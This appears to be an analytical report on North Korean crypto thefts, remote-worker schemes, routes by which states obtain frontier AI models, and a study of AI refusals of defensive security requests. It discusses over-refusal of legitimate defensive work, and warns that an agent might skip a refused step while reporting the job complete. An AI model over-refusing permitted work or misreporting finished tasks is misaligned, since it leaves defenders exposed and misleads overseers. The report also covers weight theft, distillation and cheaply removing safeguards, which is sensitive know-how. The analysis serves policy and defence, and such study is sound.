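Most of the country's hacking expertise belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes the bureau in detail. The team represents 11 governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, and monitors the sanctions now that the UN's own panel of experts no longer exists. Its report counts at least seven hacking groups in one branch of the bureau. One of these, TraderTraitor, grew out of a team that the bureau formed in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency. Moranbong University supplies the bureau with talented graduates, often from well-connected families.

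The monitoring team thinks the programme is approaching the sophistication of China's and Russia's. The team's member governments all enforce sanctions on North Korea, so they have some reason to stress the danger, but TraderTraitor's record fits at least OC4 on RAND's scale.

Estimates of staff and spending are little better than guesses. South Korea's intelligence service put the number of North Korean hackers at about 8,400 in 2024, up from 6,800 two years earlier. A spending figure still in common use, $400 million to $800 million a year, is one RAND took from a 2015 news story.

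Theft is easier to measure, because anyone can read a blockchain, the shared ledger of cryptocurrency payments. The monitoring team attributes at least $1.19 billion of thefts in 2024 to North Korea. The US State Department put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* gives a 2026 total of $7.4 billion by 30 October.

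Even the 2024 thefts were worth more than the highest estimate of the hacking budget, though launderers take a share. The monitoring team calculates that the thefts made up about a third of the country's foreign currency revenue that year, which implies a total of roughly $3.6 billion. The 2026 thefts come to twice that total. Other companies have since frozen a large part of the money, but North Korea could still end up with more than it earned from all foreign sources in 2024.

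The thieves also risk little. In July 2024 American prosecutors announced charges against Rim Jong Hyok, a North Korean hacker, over ransomware attacks on five American hospitals and medical providers, but he can avoid trial by staying in North Korea.

### The Bybit theft

Cryptocurrency exchanges keep most of their customers' coins in cold wallets, whose private keys stay offline. Bybit required several people to sign each transfer out of its cold wallet for ether. The signers prepared these transfers on a web page run by Safe, a supplier of wallet software.

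The hackers first got into a Safe developer's computer in early February 2025 and used it to reach the company's cloud account. On 19 February they changed the web page's code so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit.

Two days later Bybit's staff set up a routine transfer. The page showed the amount and destination they expected, but it sent their signing devices a different request, which would replace the program controlling the wallet with one the hackers had written. The devices did not show the request in an easily readable form, and the signers approved it. The hackers took about 400,000 ether and some related tokens, worth almost $1.5 billion, and removed their code from Safe's page within minutes.

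Bybit initially knew only that a hacker had taken control of an ether wallet and moved its contents to an unidentified address, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. The monitoring team found that North Korea had also reached its victims through suppliers in two large thefts in 2024. Those victims were the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, which closed, and India's WazirX, which lost 45% of its users' assets and stopped normal operations. Bybit was able to cover its customers' losses.

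The thieves converted most of the ether to bitcoin, largely through THORChain, an exchange service with no central operator, and spread it over thousands of addresses. Bybit offered rewards to anyone who helped recover the money. In April 2025 its chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that just under 4% was frozen and that investigators had lost track of more than a quarter. By September, according to the monitoring team, North Korea had turned all of the Bybit money into ordinary currency, though this presumably excludes the frozen part.

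On 26 February, five days after the theft, the FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor. It published a list of the thieves' addresses but little of its reasoning. Independent investigators had already noticed the thieves mixing Bybit's coins with coins stolen earlier from the exchange Phemex. Mixing is good evidence that two thefts are connected, because moving coins out of an address requires its key, but two groups of thieves could also be using the same launderer. That is less likely here because the mixing happened very early, and the monitoring team later attributed both thefts to TraderTraitor.

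### Binance and the other thefts of 2026

Four thefts account for almost all of the 2026 total. Two cryptocurrency platforms, Drift and KelpDAO, lost nearly $300 million each in April. The exchange Bitget lost more than $387 million in the autumn. On 29 October the thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange.

The hackers spent five months preparing the Binance theft, according to the company's incident report, as described in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). In June an engineer looking for a popular AI coding tool downloaded a malicious program. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the hackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.

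In September the hackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the engineer went through several interviews with a fake company, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, and then had to download a coding test. The test contained malware that Binance's security software missed. On 20 October the hackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transfers.

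The thieves first transferred almost $400 million. After Binance noticed and began to investigate, the thieves took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin. Most of the money was gone in about 20 minutes. Binance lost time because it had to invent a procedure for revoking the thieves' access during the attack.

Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. If a defender stops each attempt with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

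1 − sⁿ

A defender that stops 98% of attempts has a 69% chance of missing at least one in 58. To keep that chance below 10%, it would have to stop more than 99.8%. The formula understates the risk because it assumes that attempts are independent, but the infection that Binance caught in June helped the hackers choose later targets. A criminal gang that needs income is less able than a state to fund so many failed attempts.

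North Korea denies any part in the theft. Kim Yo Jong, a senior official, called the accusation "absurd".

### How the remote-worker scheme works

The monitoring team found North Korean IT workers in at least eight countries, with 1,000 to 1,500 of them in China. Others work from North Korea. A worker applies for a remote programming job with a stolen or borrowed identity, often an American's. The employer ships a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. Prosecutors call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm. The salary goes through the accomplice's accounts or a payment service.

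In July 2025 a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in her home in Arizona, to 102 months in prison. According to the Justice Department, her operation used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. In June 2025 the department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. That November it announced guilty pleas from five people whose schemes affected more than 136 American companies.

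Most of the people imprisoned in these cases are accomplices. American prosecutors also charged 14 North Koreans in December 2024 over a scheme that allegedly earned at least $88 million in about six years, but the United States can arrest them only if they travel to a country that cooperates with it.

The same indictment alleges that managers ordered workers to earn at least $10,000 a month each. If every North Korean worker in China did so, they would bring in $120 million to $180 million a year. That is far less than the hackers steal, but the income is steadier.

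Some workers also steal from their employers. In its list for 2024, the monitoring team attributes nine cryptocurrency thefts to IT workers, worth about $23 million in total, while TraderTraitor took about $1 billion in ten thefts. An insider apparently gets access more easily than an outside hacker but usually works for a much smaller company.

Data theft is harder to value. One of the cases announced in June 2025 involved a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors say an overseas conspirator used a remote worker's laptop to get into its files and took export-controlled technical data. A similar worker at a leading AI developer might be able to access model weights.

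The scheme seems to be growing. The chief executive of Pindrop, a company that detects fake voices and video, told Sabin (2026), in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, that North Koreans made up one in 343 job applicants in 2025 and one in 47 across its customers in 2026. Part of this sevenfold rise may come from better detection or from new customers who already suspected a problem. Pindrop also benefits if employers are worried.

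### What North Koreans do with AI

AI developers have published much better evidence about the remote workers than about the large thefts. In January 2025 Google reported that North Koreans had used its Gemini models to draft cover letters and research jobs. The following month OpenAI banned accounts used to produce false CVs and excuses for avoiding video calls. In August 2025 Anthropic described workers at large American technology companies who seemed unable to write basic code or hold a professional conversation in English without its Claude models.

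Anthropic's finding is the most worrying of these for employers. North Korea used to need a programmer with good English for each job, and training one takes years. If a much weaker programmer can now keep the job with a model's help, North Korea can place more people.

Refusals are a poor defence here because each request looks harmless. Honest applicants also ask for better cover letters, and honest employees ask how to fix bugs. Developers have to work out who is asking, for example by looking for many accounts that share one connection but claim different names. The hospital engineer has the opposite problem, because an honest request looks like an attack.

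Google has since reported uses closer to hacking. In November 2025 it described a group that asked Gemini for help with code to steal cryptocurrency. In February 2026 it described another that used Gemini to profile employees at security and defence companies and to look up specific technical jobs and salaries. These reports would miss any group that used an open-weight model.

It is uncertain whether AI helped with the Binance theft. Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026) reports that some security experts, citing the complexity and precision of recent attacks, suspect North Korean hackers of using AI to research targets and write convincing messages to them. But good human planners can also produce complex and precise attacks, and Constantin (2026) points out in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that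 nobody has confirmed the suspicion.

The speed of the laundering is also weak evidence that the thieves used AI. They made about 40,000 transactions and moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic. Its co-founder Tom Robinson thinks ordinary automation under human supervision is more likely than an AI agent (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). A script is cheaper and more predictable than a model for a task this repetitive.

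### Which defences worked

Tracing has been very good at showing who stole the money but fairly poor at getting it back. Investigators can follow coins on public blockchains, but recovering them also requires someone who can freeze them. The companies that issue stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze those tokens, but nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether.

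This probably explains much of the difference between the two largest thefts. Bybit lost mostly ether, and investigators froze about 4%. Binance lost many kinds of coin, and TRM Labs counted nearly $2.7 billion frozen by stablecoin issuers and the Arbitrum network's security council, which can intervene in emergencies. Binance puts the figure at $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss. All of the $2.4 billion that the thieves still held on 30 October was in assets with no issuer.

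The FBI has asked the whole cryptocurrency industry to block the thieves' wallet addresses. Several platforms answered that they are decentralised and cannot block anyone. A list of addresses also goes out of date within seconds if the money keeps moving to new wallets.

Freezing stolen coins may not hurt North Korea much. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands the coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. With a lump sum, the launderers bear the loss if an exchange later freezes the coins. They would presumably pay less for the next batch, so freezing would still cost North Korea money, but later and less directly.

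Sanctions have a worse record. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from thefts and IT work. Some of the team's members gave China most of the relevant information in 2024, including names, but the activity continued. The team also dates North Korea's turn to cryptocurrency to about 2017, when tighter sanctions were hurting its economy. Sanctions gave the country a stronger motive to steal, even if they may have also denied it money for weapons.

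Ordinary banks have done better. In 2016 North Korean hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got $81 million. Brian Peretti, a former chief technology officer at the US Treasury, told Claims Journal that regulations require checks at both the sending and the receiving bank. These checks also slow down honest customers, a delay that cryptocurrency users have mostly chosen to avoid.

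Identity checks on job applicants work only if they test more than documents. A stolen identity belongs to a real person, so it can pass a background check. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. Its security staff caught him when his new laptop began to load malware. Employers can take several precautions without an advanced model. The monitoring team recommends checking bank details against other documents, restricting remote-control software and refusing to pay wages in cryptocurrency. An employer could also make new staff collect their laptops in person, which would be difficult for somebody in China.

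### Whether less restricted AI would have saved Bybit

Restrictions on AI would probably not have kept Bybit from detecting the theft. Bybit needed a way to warn its signers that the request on their devices did not match the web page. Ordinary software could already decode such a request, and even a heavily restricted model would have had no reason to refuse the task. Safe also had two days in which it could have compared the code on its live page with the version its developers had approved.

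The signers saw what looked like a normal transfer. The fault lay mostly in a procedure that let several people approve a transaction after looking at the same compromised page. Adding more signers would not have helped unless at least one of them had checked the transaction another way.

The same could happen with a restricted AI system that needs human approval. If an attacker controls what the approver sees, the approval offers no protection, so the approver needs a separate way to check what the system is about to do.

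The Binance case is another reason for some limits on a defender's AI. The hackers used an internal AI tool as they moved from one engineer's computer to the wallet developers' systems. If the tool had wide access to colleagues' machines, tighter permissions might have stopped or slowed them there. A more capable tool with the same access could have made the attack worse.

Stronger AI might have helped Binance elsewhere. A model allowed to analyse malware might have recognised the fake coding test that the security software missed. During the theft, waiting for human approval would have given the thieves time to take more. But a fixed rule stopping all transfers after the first $400 million would have needed no AI, and in the best case it would have prevented about 94% of the loss. That estimate may be too high, because the thieves used other mechanisms for later transfers, which a rule covering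 only the signing service might not have stopped.

According to *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026), Binance has since hired three security firms to review its procedures. It has also expanded its use of AI to spot unusual behaviour, a task restricted models can do.

### Other smaller states

Iran has patience, legal cover and trained staff, which would help almost any state attack a company. A defender facing Iranian hackers should also expect repeated attempts, some through suppliers and false job offers.

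The financial part of North Korea's example applies less well to Iran. Iran has oil to sell and has used its best-known hacking operations for spying and sabotage. It also has more to lose from being caught. After Iranian hackers attacked Albanian government systems in 2022, Albania cut diplomatic relations. In June 2025 a group hostile to Iran took about $90 million from Nobitex, the country's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and destroyed it by sending it to addresses that nobody can use. North Korea has fewer foreign ties to lose and no comparable exchange to attack. The monitoring team calls North Korea "highly risk-acceptant", and a government with more at stake would probably choose its targets more carefully, at least in peacetime.

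Sabotage also changes which defences help. An exchange can sometimes freeze stolen coins, but a hospital has no equivalent remedy once an attack has wiped its computers, so slow human approval could do more damage there than it did at Bybit.

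## How a smaller state could obtain a frontier model

North Koreans have used Claude, Gemini and other commercial models, whose developers can watch for misuse and close accounts. A state might prefer a frontier model (one of the most capable models) that nobody else can monitor or switch off. It could steal the weights, buy access from the developer, train its own model on a better model's answers, or download the best free model. The costs below exclude the computers needed to run the model.

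| Route | Likely cost | Delay | What the state ends up with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, if it takes many attempts | Probably a year or more | A complete copy that the developer can't monitor or recall |
| Purchase | Ordinary fees for access, or billions for a national data centre | Days for access, years for a data centre | Use of the best models, with refusals, monitoring and a risk of losing access |
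| Distillation | Millions for the answers, plus the cost of training | Months | An imitation, strongest in the skills it copied |
| Free download | Almost nothing | Hours, but the model itself is some months behind | A complete copy of a weaker model |

### Stealing the weights

RAND asked experts how likely attackers at each level were to succeed with each method of stealing weights, and combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20% and 5 means a chance above 80%. Comparing the scores for OC3 and OC4 shows where a state's backing helps.

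| Method | OC3 | OC4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tricking employees | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing employees | 4 | 4 |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 4 | 5 |
| Attacking through services or equipment the company uses | 4 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 |

The experts thought a criminal group could bribe or blackmail an engineer about as easily as an intelligence agency could. States do better where an attack requires wiretaps, a large supply of zero-days, or an agent who can get a job at the company. The score of 3 for planted employees dates from 2024 and may now be too low, given how many companies have hired North Korean remote workers. However, few of those jobs would come with access to a frontier model's weights.

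These scores make theft look easier than it is. They are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. If a theft takes three steps and each has a 70% chance of success, the whole theft has about a 34% chance. If a well-defended laboratory halves the chance at each step, the total drops to about 4%.

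But a state can try more than once, and twenty independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, would give it a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. At RAND's ceiling of $10 million for an OC4 operation, the twenty attempts would cost $200 million, far less than North Korea stole in cryptocurrency in 2024. This calculation probably overstates the state's chances, because a laboratory that catches one attempt is likely to make the next one harder.

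### What the laboratories protect against

RAND also describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each designed to stop attackers at the matching level of operational capacity. A company at SL3 can likely stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee. It keeps the weights in a few tightly managed places and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. It needs two independent layers of security because an attacker may already have a zero-day or an accomplice on the staff.

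SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and relies more on hardware. The weights stay on isolated machines with physical limits on how fast data can leave. Such limits can work because a frontier model takes up terabytes, while its answers are short. Suppose one machine serves 100 people and sends each 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second, about 20 kilobytes a second in total. A thief who used that whole allowance would need more than three years to copy a two-terabyte model. But with a hundred such machines, copying would take less than two weeks, so a company with many servers also has to detect unusual traffic.

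The laboratories' published standards seem closer to SL3 than to SL4. The ASL-3 standard that Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but explicitly not states that single out the company. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, and lower levels for most other dangerous abilities. The laboratories may have improved their security since, but outsiders can't easily check. Mitch, Malone and colleagues warn in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025) that self-regulation is likely to leave security uneven across the industry because it relies on market forces.

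No leading laboratory is publicly known to have lost a frontier model's weights to a break-in. RAND counts one leak of a top model, arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaked after the developers had shared them with outsiders. The lack of known break-ins is only weak evidence of good security, because national security experts told RAND that the public never hears of most attacks by well-resourced states.

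### Stealing the research instead

A thief could also take the methods that laboratories use to train better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found in 2026 that these algorithmic insights are harder to guard than weights. A company can restrict weights to a few servers, but its researchers need to discuss their methods, write them down and use them in code. A thief may need only a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so limits on data leaving the network protect methods much less than weights. Former employees are also a risk, and an internal AI assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal a method to an unauthorized person.

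Still, a smaller state would gain less from stolen insights than from stolen weights, because it would have to train a model itself. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and those sums exclude the long research programme behind each model. Insights are more useful to a country that already has AI laboratories and plenty of chips. Most smaller states would use them to improve a model they had obtained another way.

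### Buying access

Buying access is the fastest way for a smaller state to use the best models, but it is also the easiest to lose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to both after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A foreign ministry that had moved its work to either model would have lost access for more than two weeks.

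A government that buys access to a model lets the developer refuse its requests and monitor its use. That is acceptable for running a tax office, and even for some defensive security work, especially if the developer gives vetted defenders a stronger model. But bought access is poorly suited to a spy agency that wants to break into phones, because the developer might refuse the work, keep a record of it and close the account.

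Some states also want the computers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. A country with that many chips could run almost any model it obtained, although these purchases did not include a frontier model's weights.

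Buying access to a model can also make it easier to steal. If a developer serves the model from a data centre in the buyer's country, the weights are stored there, and the local government can influence the building's power supply, its guards and its staff's work permits. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of targeting organisations on their own soil. Confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even while a chip is using them, would help, and RAND gave OC4 attackers only a 20% to 40% chance of breaking into physically hardened hardware. A host government caught stealing the weights would also risk losing access to future chips and models. That risk might restrain a rich Gulf state that plans to buy more. A government that expects sanctions anyway has less to lose, though nobody is likely to offer it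 such a data centre.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training a weaker "student" model on a stronger model's outputs so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. The person doing it sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains the student to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The disputed cases involve companies that copied a competitor's model without permission.

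In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September it was attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to the same operators, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The two Alibaba figures can't be added together because their periods overlap.

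The Alibaba operators mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. At the peak, they made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is more than 800 exchanges per account per day, which ought to be easy to notice. Operators can avoid some attention by spreading requests over several cloud services and switching automatically when one blocks an account.

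Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it is not the only accuser. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They published this in September, less than four months after Fable 5's release. The agencies also have an interest in the dispute, because the United States wants to slow China's AI development. The general finding that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale seems solid, but the claim that their own research contributed little is much less certain.

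A smaller state could probably afford the answers. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, the total cost would be about $3.8 million, well below the OC4 ceiling. Stolen cards or passwords would reduce it further. A state might not need its own accounts. The Hacker News reports that some proxy services that resell access to American models also save their customers' conversations without consent and sell the transcripts to AI laboratories.

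Using the answers well is harder. The state needs a good student model, chips to train it, and people who can tell useful answers from bad ones. The American agencies advise developers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful, which is why the Chinese companies built systems to check the quality of the answers. A spy agency with a few engineers might train on the altered data without noticing. According to the American agencies, DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the distilled data, so the state shouldn't take it as the price of a comparable model.

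In 2024, RAND gave both OC3 and OC4 attackers a score of 2 for distillation, but noted that the method could change very quickly. The 2026 campaigns suggest that this score is now too low for a large AI company. They are weaker evidence about a smaller state, which could more plausibly copy one skill, such as writing a certain kind of code, into a model someone else had trained.

A distilled model may also lack abilities its buyer wants most. If Claude refuses to write an exploit, the transcript contains only the refusal. General programming skill still carries over, and it would help with exploits once someone had trained the distilled model not to refuse. Models copied this way are unlikely to keep Anthropic's safeguards, the company argues.

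For most smaller states, the easiest way to benefit from distillation is to let Chinese companies do it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of strong models, which anyone can download.

### Downloading an open-weight model

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the most capable models by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, but the best open-weight models are still only some months behind. The gap may be wider than test scores suggest, because a model distilled from a better one can do well on familiar kinds of problems but struggle with a long, unusual job, which is closer to what breaking into a well-defended company involves.

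Whoever holds such a model can remove its safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed this in 2023 with Meta's Llama 2-Chat models. After a little extra training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, even the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, rarely refused such requests. The researchers spent less than $200 and needed one graphics chip. The same method would take more chips on a frontier-sized model, but a government could easily pay for it.

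Someone who stole a frontier model would probably have to remove its refusals too, but could practise on free models first.

Theft is less attractive than it appears, because a state that spends $200 million to steal a model gains a lead of some months over everyone who waits for a comparable open-weight model. The lead would be longer if the state stole a model that the laboratory had not yet released, or if open-weight developers fell behind.

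### What it costs to run a stolen model

A state that has a model's weights also needs computers to run it, and how many depends on what the state wants to do. A fairly ambitious use would be to run a thousand AI agents continuously for a year. The table's assumptions for this case are round numbers for a large model on recent Nvidia chips.

| Item | Assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | The model takes up 2 terabytes, and each chip has 288 gigabytes | 16 chips hold one copy, with 2.6 terabytes left for the agents' working memory |
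| Speed | One copy serves 100 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second | 10 copies, or 160 chips |
| Power | 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling | 320 kilowatts |
| Hardware | $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server | $8 million |
| Electricity | 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | About $280,000 a year |
| Staff | Ten engineers at $200,000 each | $2 million a year |

The first year would cost a little over $10 million, close to the OC4 budget for a single operation. RAND's figures give a similar total. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens in 2024. A thousand agents each writing 50 tokens a second would produce about 1.6 trillion tokens in a year, which would cost just under $8 million at that price.

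The least certain assumption is the number of agents each copy can serve. Agents read much more than they write, and one that keeps a long record of its work in memory leaves less room for others. The state would need 800 chips and about $43 million if a copy could serve only 20 agents, but 32 chips and less than $4 million if it could serve 500. North Korea or a large crime syndicate could afford any of these amounts, although few ransomware groups would have a reason to spend them.

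A thousand agents running continuously work as many hours as about 4,400 full-time workers. South Korea estimates that North Korea's entire hacking workforce is about 8,400 people. The comparison does not measure the quality of the work, and a state would soon run out of targets that agents could attack without expert help. But it does suggest that labour would no longer limit the number of attacks.

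Power would not be much of an obstacle either. The system would draw 320 kilowatts, about as much as a few hundred homes, which is too little to make the building stand out. The largest AI data centres need hundreds of megawatts or more.

### Export rules

American export rules stop or delay sales of advanced chips to many buyers, but they work better against training a frontier model than against running one. The 160 chips in the example would fit into 20 servers, which one lorry could carry. They are less than half a percent of the number either Gulf company may buy. Even if smuggling doubled the hardware price, the first year would cost less than $20 million.

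The state could also rent chips abroad. At $5 per chip per hour, 160 chips would cost about $7 million a year. But it would have to load the stolen weights onto a cloud company's machines, and a company that checked its customers carefully might notice who was paying or what they were running.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule is not aimed at smaller states, and 160 chips probably wouldn't count as significant computing power.

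The rule could affect smaller states more through the free, open-weight models they download. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If other Chinese laboratories slowed down as much, open-weight models would fall further behind the frontier, and smaller states would have more reason to steal an American model.

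China may also restrict AI exports. On 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. A smaller state could therefore keep every Chinese model it has downloaded and would probably still get new ones. The controls would matter more to a government that wanted a Chinese company to install an unpublished model in a government data centre, since Beijing could refuse permission or ask for something in return.

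### How long a stolen model stays useful

A thief gets a model as it was on the day of the theft, while the laboratory keeps improving its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, training a model to match the stolen one two years later would take an eighth of the original computing power. Other developers could then afford to do so, and one would probably release its model for free. The thief could train the stolen model further but would lack the researchers and chips to keep up.

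The stolen model would also be of little use against a piece of software once defenders with newer models had fixed every flaw it could find.

The opposing view is that one copy is enough, because a model that can write a working exploit today can still write it in two years. The thief can copy the model without limit, run it on more chips, and train it for one purpose. The thief can also sell it, as somebody evidently did with the Coruna exploits, and the buyer would not need the seller's engineers to keep it running. The developer can't get the model back. If the thief wants it for something defenders can't patch against, such as designing a weapon, a few weeks of use may be enough.

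How quickly a stolen model loses its usefulness depends mainly on the target. Apple and Google can use the newest models to repair their own code, so a thief attacking them has perhaps a few months before its advantage starts to fade. It might do a lot in that time, including trying to steal the next model. A two-year-old model is enough to attack a hospital with a two-year-old flaw in its remote-access system, and a free one might work just as well. A smaller state that wants to spy on well-protected people therefore has the strongest reason to steal a frontier model, while one that mostly wants money from careless companies doesn't need to.

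## What restrictions cost defenders: evidence from two competitions

A government that has stolen or downloaded a model can remove its refusals, but a hospital that rents one over the internet can't. We rarely learn how much refusals hinder defenders in real attacks, because victims seldom publish what they asked an AI to do. Two competitions provide some numbers. In one, students used chatbots to help defend computer networks, and researchers counted the refusals. In the other, AI agents attacked and defended identical machines.

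### Refusals in a student contest

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, American student teams keep live systems running while professional hackers attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the contest to three models, which refused 12.2% overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

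Software identified refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help" or "could be used for". To check it, three of the researchers read 200 answers, half of which the software had flagged, and counted only 35% of the 200 as refusals. The reported 80% agreement between the readers and the software implies that about a third of the flagged answers were false alarms and that about five of the 100 unflagged answers were missed refusals. Campbell and colleagues call their refusal rates upper bounds because of the false alarms. But the software flagged only a small share of the whole collection, so the missed refusals could roughly cancel out the false alarms.

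The best-known result is that models refused 30.5% of requests containing one of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but they did not test the same request in two wordings, so students who wrote "payload" may have been asking for riskier things. The percentages also imply that only about 120 requests contained such a word, so most of the 291 refusals must have had another cause.

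Campbell and colleagues found that the overall meaning of a request predicted refusal better than the listed words and claims of authority did. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the meaning ranked a refused request above an answered one 83% of the time. One that used only those words and claims did so 57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models seem to refuse requests that resemble attacks, and much defensive work resembles an attack.

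Refusals were most common for system hardening (closing off ways into a computer), at 43.8%, and malware analysis, at 34.3%. No log analysis request was refused. The hardening figure may rest on few requests, because a request counted as hardening only if it used a term such as "harden" or "lock down" and did not fit any of three earlier categories.

Models refused more often when students stated their authority, for example by writing that they were on the defending team (21.8% against 11.6%). After the researchers removed such statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This is stronger evidence than the keyword comparison, but the paper describes rewriting only refused requests. Models' answers vary, so they would probably have accepted some of these requests on a second try with the original wording. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both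 an attack word and a claim of authority, appears to be based on about ten requests.

A model has some reason to ignore claims of authority, since attackers can make them too. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) treats authorisation as impossible to verify reliably. Some of the students' requests were also hard to recognise as defence. One student, who wanted to train a team, asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The study counts the model's refusal as a failure because the request came from a legitimate contest, but an attacker could use the same program.

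Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score, but they report no result. The study therefore shows that refusals happened but not that they lowered any team's score. Its models also date from 2024, and student networks are simpler than a large company's.

### What a refusal costs an agent

A student who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, look up the answer or do the work by hand, but an agent may have no instructions for handling a refusal. Campbell and colleagues warn that it could skip the step and still report the job as complete, leaving the system open to attack.

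Refusals also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent has to investigate an intrusion, analyse the malware and harden the machine, and meets refusals at the rates in the student study (18.9%, 34.3% and 43.8%). If the refusals are independent, its chance of getting through all three steps is

0.811 × 0.657 × 0.562 ≈ 30%

The true figure could easily be higher, because the software that counted refusals included some responses that weren't refusals, and a model that accepts one step may be more likely to accept the next.

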